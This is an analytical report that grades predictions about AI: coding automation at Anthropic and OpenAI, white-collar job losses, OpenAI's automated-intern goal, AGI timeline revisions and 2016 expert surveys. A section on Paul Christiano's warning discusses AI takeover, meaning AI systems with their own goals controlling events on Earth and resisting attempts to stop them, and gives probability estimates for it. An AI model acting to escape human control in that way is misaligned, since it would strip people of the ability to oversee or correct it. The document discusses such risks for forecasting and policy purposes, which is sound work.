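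People can still write a fair amount of code when AI writes a very high share of it, because total output can grow. According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At that rate, an engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would merge 800. If Claude wrote 80% of them, the other 160 would exceed the engineer's whole output in 2024, and if it wrote 90%, 80 would remain. The engineer would not have written all of the remaining lines, because other software generated some of them.

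Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa, of the evaluation group METR, thinks it is still informative. He argues that if the rest of the job took half of people's time and strictly limited what they could finish, faster coding could at most have doubled the amount of code. He concludes that Anthropic's researchers have plausibly become more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree. His argument is weaker if much of the extra code is the nearly worthless kind that Redwood Research describes.

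Direct estimates of the speed-up vary. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that they produced four times as much with the company's best model as they would without AI. Anthropic suspected the true figure was lower, and in August it said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic from outside. Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration, and that the 1.9 estimate drops to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic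 redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Measures that count tasks or working time are more useful than counts of lines of code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs, with each task weighted by the time a person would need for it. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad instruction, with a person supervising. Claude supplied some of the ratings itself, so the figure isn't fully independent, but it is still far below the share of code Claude was writing, which was the large majority.

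OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives similar results. The 46% success rate for research tasks of two to four hours counts only tasks that agents finished without help. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35%, up from 13% in March. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) highlights this contrast.

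One of the agents' weakest areas was a kind of programming, although some engineers at the company say AI writes all their code. Both can be true, because an agent may write every line of a change while an engineer repeatedly stops it to explain that it is solving the wrong problem. The Rundown AI points out that the improvement since March may also be partly due to researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

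### The rest of the software engineer's job

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei made a much stronger forecast. He said that AI might be six to twelve months away from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from start to finish. That includes the tasks he had left to people the year before. The twelve months end in January 2027, so the forecast is not yet due.

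The "all" in Amodei's prediction will almost certainly turn out to be wrong. Anthropic wrote in mid-2026 that large gaps remained in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, and OpenAI's agents still fail at most tasks of four to eight hours without help. Outside the AI companies, fewer than half of GitHub's pull requests in September started with an agent's draft.

Claude could be close to doing most of Anthropic's research and development work. If its share kept growing by about four percentage points a month, it would reach about 47% in January. In May 2026 Claude also succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it in Claude Code, up from 26% six months earlier. But another copy of Claude judged what counted as success, and people choose which tasks to give it.

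MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* quotes Amodei as saying that a company where Claude writes 90% of the code usually needs "just as many software engineers", and perhaps more, because each can get more done. That is consistent with the arithmetic above and with what happened to radiologists, but harder to reconcile with his earlier warning about office work in general.

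### Half of entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years. Nothing of the kind had happened by May 2026, the earliest date in that range, but the prediction isn't due until May 2030.

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026). Hiring had stalled, and the number of people on employers' payrolls fell by 6,000. For unemployment to reach even 10%, about ten million more Americans would have to be out of work. This is possible by 2030, since the rate rose from 5% to 10% in less than two years during the financial crisis.

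The overall unemployment rate could miss much of what Amodei was worried about, though. If a company stops hiring graduates, nobody loses a job, and the graduates may stay at university or work in a shop, so they don't count as unemployed. Figures for office work are therefore more relevant, and they are worse. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring, not layoffs.

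The youngest programmers seem to have done particularly badly. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* mentions a Stanford study in which entry-level software employment had fallen nearly 20% since late 2022, while demand for experienced engineers held steady.

People disagree about how much of this AI caused. The Burning Glass report names it only as a possible cause. The argument for blaming AI is that the damage is concentrated among beginners, in an occupation where AI is unusually good, and that the easiest way for a company to reduce its staff is to not replace people who leave. The main argument against is that entry-level software employment began to fall around the time ChatGPT came out, more than two years before Claude Code. At that point, AI could do little of a junior programmer's job. Interest rates had also just risen steeply, and technology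 companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back.

AI is therefore unlikely to have started the decline, but it may well be prolonging it. Comparing occupations could show whether AI is now the main cause. If it is, the gap should keep widening in the occupations where agents have improved most, such as programming, even as interest rates fall. Office jobs that AI does badly should have declined about as much as those it does well if high interest rates and the pandemic boom explain the decline.

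Layoffs provide less support for Amodei. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers ordinarily lay off more than 1.5 million people a month. The count depends on what companies say, and a chief executive may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales. Goldman does think AI is reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that data centre construction has created 319,000 more jobs than the earlier trend would have, though few people laid off from fields such as graphic design are likely to have taken them.

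Even if AI had caused the whole shortfall of 1.5 million jobs, and each missing job had left one person unemployed, that would account for just under one percentage point of unemployment. For Amodei's warning to come true, unemployment would have to rise at least six points from its current rate. Entry-level jobs have fallen by nearly 20% in one of the most exposed occupations, which is far short of losing half of all entry-level jobs. Companies could also close off office careers to beginners while overall unemployment stays low, in which case only part of the warning would come true.

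The warning will be hard to grade in 2030. Official statistics record people's occupations and ages, not whether their jobs are "entry-level", so graders will have to choose a substitute measure. Amodei also committed himself to very little by saying "could". If unemployment is 5% in May 2030, he can say that it was only a risk, or that governments prevented it because of warnings like his.

### OpenAI's research intern

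Amodei can't do much on his own to bring unemployment to 10%. OpenAI had far more control over whether it met the goals it announced in October 2025, which were to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* reported that OpenAI had reached the first goal "according to our measurements".

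The company defined an intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days". Gear Live (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. The definition is also lenient, because it covers only well-defined tasks, has a person direct the work and sets no minimum success rate. From January to July, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and those tasks were shorter than the "few days" in the definition.

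OpenAI could reasonably reply that human interns also work on problems somebody else has chosen, need correcting, and sometimes come back with nothing useful. By that standard the company may well have met its goal. Its researchers were certainly using agents as junior staff. By mid-August agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day that a person worked. Fewer researchers were coming to the office hours where other teams helped them fix their experiments, and one team had dropped its sessions to work on other improvements.

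When OpenAI set the goal in 2025, it gave no threshold for what would count as an "intern". A grader might have required an agent to finish half of all two-day tasks without help, or to produce one publishable result over a summer. OpenAI's agents might have passed one of these tests and failed the other. An outsider can confirm only that the agents meet the 2026 definition, so the goal is marked "cannot be graded" rather than "met".

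Amodei's forecast about code gave a percentage without specifying whose code it covered, which gave him similar freedom. After the first deadline, he defended it with figures from Anthropic, where it was closest to being true and where he had the most influence over the result. A chief executive can raise the share of AI-written code by giving all staff the tool, and the share rises further if they use it to produce unnecessary scripts. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so there is no reason to suspect it of deliberately inflating the figure. But the 90% forecast would have been much better evidence of foresight if it had come true at companies that don't sell coding agents.

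Ng's forecast about his own employer's cars failed even though the company controlled the work, because the cars had to drive on public roads, where outsiders could see whether anyone was at the wheel. Companies have the most freedom in judging their own forecasts when both the work and the measurements stay inside the company. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that outside graders are of limited help if the company can redact their findings.

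OpenAI still has time to fix this for its March 2028 goal. It could publish a definition of "automated AI researcher" now, with a minimum success rate, and let an outside group choose the research problems and keep them secret until the deadline. The group would also need to record every time a person stepped in, since OpenAI said in its September report that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

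## Dates given for human-level AI, 2011 to 2026

Several leading researchers now give dates for human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), that are close to March 2028, OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher. None of those dates has passed, and they are hard to compare because the researchers are predicting different things. In the table, "superintelligence" means AI much better than people at almost everything.

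| Speaker and date | What would arrive | When | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | By 2028 | 50% |
| Bengio, 2019 | Human-level AI | Possibly after "a very long time" | None |
| Hinton, March 2023 | General-purpose AI | By 2043 | "May be" |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | January 2027 to January 2028 | None |
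| Hinton, April 2025 | Superintelligence | 2029 to 2044 | "A good chance" by 2035 |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | AI with every human cognitive ability | 2031 to 2036 | 50% "within the decade" |
| Amodei, January 2026 | "Nobel-level" research in several fields | By January 2028 | None |
| LeCun, 2026 | Machines as intelligent as humans in all domains | "At some point" | "No question" |
| Legg, September 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | By 2028 | 50% |
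| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with every human cognitive ability | Late 2028 to late 2029 | None |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that outdoes the best human AI researchers | 2027 | Likely, without a slowdown |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | By November 2027 | About a third, without a slowdown |

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has kept to his date the longest. Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, wrote that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. After working out his beliefs more carefully, he still thought 2025 was the single most likely year, with an average of 2028 and 90% confidence that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036. A commenter objected that such a narrow range needed an explanation of why other experts disagreed. Legg replied that few people followed both theoretical neuroscience and AI,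 and that those he had asked gave roughly similar dates.

According to TIME, Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 in a 2011 interview. He also gave a 10% chance by 2018 and a 90% chance by 2050, so his median had hardly moved since his earlier forecast, but his range had become much wider. In September 2026 he told the Financial Times that he still put the chance by 2028 at 50%, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告* (2026).

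That forecast is now about "minimal AGI", which, according to Frontier Voices, a site that profiles people in AI, is the point where AI stops failing at mental tasks in ways that would be surprising in a person. Legg reserves "full AGI" for the whole range of human thought, including feats like inventing new physics. He didn't make this distinction in 2009, but "roughly human level" sounds closer to minimal AGI, so it is fair to treat the 2009 and current versions as one forecast.

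Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" to mean something close to Legg's full AGI. In *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, Kahn (2026) quotes him as requiring "all the cognitive capabilities humans can" exhibit, up to those of the greatest scientists and artists. Anything that meets this standard would also be minimal AGI, so Hassabis's latest date is bolder than Legg's, although it is up to a year later.

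OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that "we are now in the AGI era" after the company released GPT-6 Astra, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, agreed. Legg disputes that AGI has arrived, even by OpenAI's definition, which is AI that can do most economically valuable mental work. He seems to be right, because in October OpenAI's agents were still failing at more than half of research tasks of two to four hours. In 2009 Legg had predicted that when human-level AI arrived, sceptics would deny it.

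### How to judge a forecast before its date

A forecast can show signs of error long before anyone knows the outcome. A rational forecaster has already taken account of everything she expects to learn, so she shouldn't be able to say which way she will change her mind. If her probability for some event might move to *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on by next year, and the chances of those moves are *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, then her probability today should be their average:

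$$p_{\text{now}} = q_1p_1 + q_2p_2 + \dots + q_kp_k$$

Suppose a researcher gives a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2030, and a major new model is due next year. She thinks there is a 25% chance that the model will impress her and she will raise her forecast to 70%. Otherwise she will lower it to 30%. Her expected forecast after the release is 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%, which matches her current one, so she is consistent. But if a disappointing model would leave her at 40%, the average is 47.5%, and she should say 47.5% now.

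A single large revision is weak evidence that a forecaster reasoned badly. A rational forecaster who starts at 10% can have up to a one in five chance of reaching 50% at some point, because a one in five chance of 50% and a four in five chance of zero average to 10%. If many researchers start at 10%, some will make that jump without having made a mistake.

A run of revisions in the same direction is more suspicious. If each revision is equally likely to go either way, three in a row will match a quarter of the time, but six in a row will match only about 3% of the time. The size of the revisions also matters. A forecaster might lower her probability slightly in every quiet month and raise it sharply after a breakthrough, and her revisions could still average zero.

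The test also works only on a fixed event and a fixed date. Someone who says "20 years away" every year is moving the date a year later every year, which is predictable and therefore irrational. Year after year, people have predicted AGI in 15 to 25 years. Some movement towards later dates is reasonable, though, because every year without human-level AI rules out the earliest possibilities. A forecaster whose date keeps getting earlier is moving it in the opposite direction.

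### Who has revised too predictably?

Hassabis revised his date for AGI three times in 2026. In January he said it was "five to 10 years" away. The Paper reports that he called it very likely within five years in April, then said three to five years in June and two to three in October. Between January and October, the middle of his range moved more than four years earlier, from mid-2033 to spring 2029. His definition of AGI stayed the same, so he had changed his mind about the timing.

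Hassabis's three moves in the same direction are weak evidence of bias, and the first may be smaller than it looks. In the same week that he said "five to 10 years", he gave a 50% chance of AGI "within the decade". If he meant by the end of 2030, his date has moved by less than two years. Kanchwala notes in *'It's Soon'* that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures. She also quotes him as saying, in his October interview with The Wall Street Journal, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." That is fine as a description of the past, but if he expects to keep moving his date nearer, he should give the nearer date now.

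His reasons seem to have changed too. In January he thought AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, because models couldn't learn continuously or from a few examples, and had weak long-term memory and planning. By April he was calling computing power the biggest bottleneck. This change alone would justify an earlier date, because companies can buy more computing power but can't plan when a breakthrough will happen.

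Hinton made one large revision to his forecast. In a March 2023 interview with CBS, transcribed in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, he said that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it "may be 20 years or less". He wouldn't rule out five years. Two months later, according to The Decoder, he recalled his old estimate as "30 to 50 years or even longer". Musto quotes him telling the American broadcaster NPR that AGI was "maybe only five years away". The Chinese business site Huxiu gives his new range as five to 20 years.

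In April 2025 Hinton said four to 19 years, which means 2029 to 2044. His 2023 range of five to 20 years meant 2028 to 2043, so his dates had moved one year later. PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* wrongly calls this a significant acceleration. But the target had risen from general-purpose AI to superintelligence, so Hinton may have become more bullish without changing his dates much. In any case he made one big jump, not a run of revisions, and the test gives no reason to call it irrational.

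In 2023 Hinton told NPR that AGI might be five years away, but he also said that year that deep learning would need another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists. An AI that can do any intellectual task can also interpret X-rays, so AGI can't be more likely by a given year than AI that matches radiologists. His two forecasts are therefore consistent only if he gave the five-year date a small probability, which his word "maybe" allows.

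Bengio said in Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth* in 2019 that human-level AI would require new ideas about how learning works and "might take a very long time". He has since become one of the most prominent people warning about its dangers. He and Hinton both changed their minds in response to the same sudden improvement in language models, so their changes of mind aren't two independent signs of bias.

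Amodei's date has hardly moved. According to Kanchwala, Amodei said at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years. At Davos a year later, he expected "Nobel-level" research in multiple fields within two years. Both periods end in January 2028, though the two predictions describe different events.

Legg's constant 50% estimate for 2028 implies that he has seen encouraging evidence since 2011, because the passing years alone should have lowered it. On his 2011 figures, with a straight line drawn between 10% in 2018 and 50% in 2028, the chance of human-level AI by 2026 was 42%. By his own account, it hasn't arrived. Of the remaining 58 points, 8 fall before 2028, which would put the chance of arrival by then at about 14%. To be back at 50%, he must think that progress since 2011 has multiplied the odds by about six, which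 is quite plausible given how much language models improved in those years.

Legg also made a shorter-term forecast that outsiders can check. At the end of 2011, he expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and the ability to solve simple new problems. The best early candidate is Gato, a 2022 DeepMind network that could chat, caption pictures, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato couldn't hear, so on a strict reading only a later system could qualify. If Gato counts, Legg's date was about two and a half years too early, a small error for an eight-year forecast of this kind.

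### The AI Futures Project's update

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group whose best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. Most of its members are forecasters rather than deep learning researchers, but its dates have influenced the wider debate. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and rapidly improves itself. The group then moved its dates later, but in 2026 it moved them earlier three times.

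AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made their dates slightly earlier in August. A much bigger change came in November. The group has moved its dates later once and earlier three times, which is an unremarkable pattern, so it passes the test more clearly than Hassabis does.

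*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) is mainly about when AI companies will have a "superhuman AI researcher". A company has one when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave even odds of it happening before 2029. All the authors now think it will probably happen in 2027. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

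Their main evidence is METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic. Crediting 80% of the increase to AI gives an AI speed-up of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the historical rate. That is five months ahead of the original scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

The authors then estimated the date in several ways:

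| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
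| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods draw on the same company or on METR's estimate, and an error in either would affect more than one row. Staff may also exaggerate how much AI helps them, as the authors acknowledge. On the other hand, the simple extrapolations leave out any further acceleration as AI automates more of the work, which would make the dates earlier.

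This measurement is surprising enough that it makes sense to doubt it as well as the model. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At 1.3, the same arithmetic gives a speed-up from AI of only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues attributed nearly all of the problem to their model, though they couldn't establish what was wrong with it. A date in 2027 is possible on this evidence, but one assessment of one company, with much of the evidence redacted, is not enough to make it likely.

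Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", which he called his most important sentence. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. He previously led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent the method of training language models on human feedback.

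In a takeover, as defined in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), AI systems with goals of their own control what happens on Earth, as people do now, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the risk over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, and hoped that governments would lower the risk by slowing it. *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected.

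Christiano gave shorter-term figures to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a few days later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of a takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if nobody slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these numbers imply at least a 30% chance of losing control once it exists. So his warning depends as much on his view that nobody knows how to control such a system as on his date for it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms "right now", partly because their security is too weak to prevent theft of the results.

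The takeover forecast is difficult to grade because a 50% forecast gets the same Brier score whatever happens, and it applies only if nobody slows down, which may not hold. The forecast of a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year is more informative, because it scores 0.11 if superintelligence hasn't arrived by November 2027 and 0.44 if it has. Even so, one such result could provide only weak evidence about Christiano's judgement, since he thinks superintelligence probably won't arrive by then.

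### Grounds for later dates

The best argument for later dates applies Amdahl's law to the parts of AI research that AI does badly. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) describes an October study in which coding agents increased the amount of code but not the amount of finished software, because people still had to review the code. If choosing research directions and judging results remain human jobs, they could slow AI research in the same way. Agents might take over these jobs too, but probably later than work that a computer can check.

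Forecasters have also expected sudden accelerations that did not happen. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonably strong arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, and that by August agents might succeed half the time on eight-hour tasks. Instead, the length of tasks agents could manage doubled every 135 days, around 50% faster than the longer-run rate of about every 210 days, with no very large jumps. Progress accelerated much more in 2026, so this example is a reason to be cautious about the exact year rather than to expect a date far in the future.

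LeCun's reason is that the field still lacks a few basic ideas. He told Manyika that an idea can take five to 30 years to get from publication to industry, as deep learning did. If a necessary idea is still missing, a delay that long would rule out most of the dates in the table. But he also recalled that companies adopted image-recognition networks within months of the first good results in 2013. Adoption is quick once an idea clearly works, but nobody can say how long it will take to find one. His argument also depends on language models not finding the missing ideas themselves.

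Weak sales are poorer evidence. OpenAI's revenue was reportedly $20 billion below earlier projections in October, and Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. But most of these forecasts are about capability, while revenue mostly measures deployment, and a laboratory could have a superhuman researcher without selling anything.

Finally, people may choose to slow down. In September Amodei proposed delaying the release of frontier models for safety reasons without stopping research entirely, and Legg called the idea worth considering. Hinton thinks AI development can't really be stopped, and told an interviewer in October that governments might have only a year or two left to prepare, according to Huxiu. A pause in training would postpone human-level AI more than delaying releases alone, which would have little effect because companies could still use unreleased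 models for research.

### What falls due by 2028

Six of these forecasts will come due by the end of 2028. None of the speakers has specified a test, so the tests below are suggestions that they could accept or reject before the dates pass.

| Deadline | Forecast | What would count as a hit |
|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | Christiano: superintelligence, about a third | AI easily beats the best people in nearly every field, on tasks that outsiders choose |
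| December 2027 | Lifland and colleagues: superhuman AI researcher, likely | With equal time and computing power, AIs alone improve a model more than the best human researchers do without AI |
| December 2027 | Lifland and colleagues: AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, 35–65% | AI beats leading experts on complete projects drawn at random from all the main white-collar occupations |
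| January 2028 | Amodei: AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | AI does better than 95% of people on at least 95% of a random sample of tasks |
| January 2028 | Amodei: "Nobel-level" research in several fields | Specialists who don't know the author rank AI's discoveries with prize-winning work in at least two sciences besides mathematics |
| December 2028 | Legg: minimal AGI, 50% | Testers search for several months and find no mental task that ordinary people can do and AI can't |

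Amodei's second test excludes mathematics because AI has already produced results of that standard in the field. His first forecast also needs a definition of "tasks". If the word includes cooking and plumbing, robotics would have to improve enormously for the forecast to come true by January 2028. Legg's "by 2028" could also mean by the start of that year, which would make his deadline twelve months earlier.

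Hassabis's range begins in October 2028, but his prediction can't be counted as a miss before October 2029. He is the only one to have proposed his own test, the Einstein Test. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Success would be hard to dispute if the training data contained no later physics, but failure would be harder to interpret because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models learn from.

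Christiano and the AI Futures Project made forecasts that apply only if nobody slows development. They should therefore define a slowdown in advance, for example as three months in which the leading companies train no larger models. Otherwise, if 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, they could cite any delayed release as the reason.

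## What surveys of machine learning researchers predicted

Famous remarks such as Hinton's and Amodei's show what a few prominent people expected. Surveys are better evidence for the field as a whole.

The most useful survey for this purpose is from 2016, because many of its forecasts can now be checked. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report it in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. Each respondent predicted when AI could feasibly do tasks picked at random from a list of 32, which ranged from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, so some tasks got as few as 24 answers. A task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to try.

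Some respondents named the years by which a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave their probabilities for fixed dates, such as ten years ahead. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, which gave everyone a probability for every year, and then averaged the curves:

$$F(t) = \frac{F_1(t) + F_2(t) + \dots + F_N(t)}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of people, and *F*₁(*t*) is the first person's probability that the task will be feasible by year *t*. The survey's median date is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%. If three people give 90%, 50% and 10% for 2030, the median date is 2030, although only one of them gave 50%.

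The table treats each median date as a deadline. Truck driving comes from a separate set of questions about jobs.

| Task | Median date | When AI did it | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | Met |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | Came close in 2019 | Cannot be graded |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not shown | Missed |
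| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | About 2023 | Met |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2021 | Met, about three years early |
| Write a school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | 2023 | Met, about three years early |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | Not shown | Not yet due |
| Beat the best Go players with no more practice games than they have had | 2034 | Not shown | Not yet due |
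| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 | Met, about 25 years early |
| Think up and prove theorems fit for top journals, routinely | 2059 | Proofs in 2026, but not the thinking up | Not yet due |

The largest forecasting error concerns the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the top student scored 90. Those problems had been public for months, but in December a start-up called Axiom solved all twelve problems on the 2025 exam, though not all of them within the six hours students are given.

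StarCraft is harder to judge. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals in January 2019, and by October it ranked above 99.8% of active players. DeepMind then moved on to other work without a formal series against the world's best. It could probably have beaten them within a year, which is all that "feasible" requires, but nobody can check. The Go question is also hard to judge, because laboratories have had little reason to attempt the task. AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, two months before the survey, so Grace and colleagues asked about winning with only as much practice as a person gets. They estimated that Lee had played about 50,000 games and AlphaGo 100 million.

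The company Aurora began driverless truck deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025, but a service on selected highways doesn't show that a machine can do a trucker's whole job more cheaply.

### Levermore's score, and an update

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, compared all 32 forecasts with what laboratories had publicly shown by February 2023. He used answers from respondents who had named years, and allowed an extra year for the definition of "feasible". He judged that 10 of the tasks had become feasible, close to the 9 or so that the researchers' probabilities implied. He thought the right count could be anywhere from 7 to 15 because many of the judgements were subjective.

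The researchers' Brier score was 0.19 in that version of his post and 0.21 in another, where Levermore also lists his verdict on each task. Both beat the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% to everything. When he made every predicted wait one and a half times as long, or correspondingly shorter, the score worsened to between 0.26 and 0.29, depending on the version. Shuffling the dates at random among the tasks gave 0.31. So the researchers had a fair idea of the overall pace and some idea of which tasks would come first.

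By Levermore's count, the researchers had given eight of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being done by then. AI had done four of them, but not StarCraft, the game Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, or laundry. It had also done six tasks that they had given less than a 50% chance, all involving language, code or images.

Several verdicts were close calls. Levermore marked the school essay as not yet feasible. In the comments on *Scoring forecasts*, someone read an essay by GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and gave it "a 5 - maybe a 6!" Levermore replied that GPT-4 probably did meet the standard. He also marked as false the claim that AI could outplay professional testers on all Atari games. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 had beaten the standard human scores on all 57 games in the usual test set, but Atari's machine had hundreds of games, so the verdict depends on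 whether "all" means the test set or every game.

The most common median forecast for the 32 tasks was ten years, so 2026 is a natural date for a second check. Translation, school essays and the Putnam raise the number of tasks achieved from 10 to at least 13. A lenient grader would add a few more, such as recognising an object after seeing one photograph of it. The researchers' probabilities implied a total of about 18.

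The Brier score depends mostly on nine tasks that the researchers had given a 90% chance within ten years. AI has clearly done four of them, including poker and answering simple factual questions. The other five are telephone banking and the four tasks on which AI had already fallen short of expectations in 2023. If all five count as failures, the score is now about 0.30, which is worse than the score for answering 50% to everything. If only laundry counts as a failure, the score is about 0.20. This calculation follows Levermore in rounding each probability down to the last one that respondents gave. Counting the games as successes is probably more accurate, because laboratories lost interest in them, so the lack of a demonstration is weak evidence that AI can't do them.

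On this evidence, researchers in 2016 were too optimistic about how soon robots and perhaps game-playing AI would advance, and far too pessimistic about AI in mathematics, so their predictions had no general bias toward caution or boldness.

### The date for human-level AI

Grace and colleagues also asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, which they defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is strict, since machines would not meet it if people still did even one task more cheaply. Later surveys repeated the question, and some respondents got a version about occupations instead.

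| Survey | Respondents | Even odds for all tasks | Even odds for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060, for an easier target | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The predicted date for machines outperforming people at all tasks barely changed between 2016 and 2022. In the 2019 survey, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked new respondents when machines could do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Machines should reach that level before they outperform everyone at every task, so the unchanged date suggests that researchers had become slightly more cautious. Forty-nine people from the 2016 survey answered the original question again, and their median prediction moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the change could easily be due to chance.

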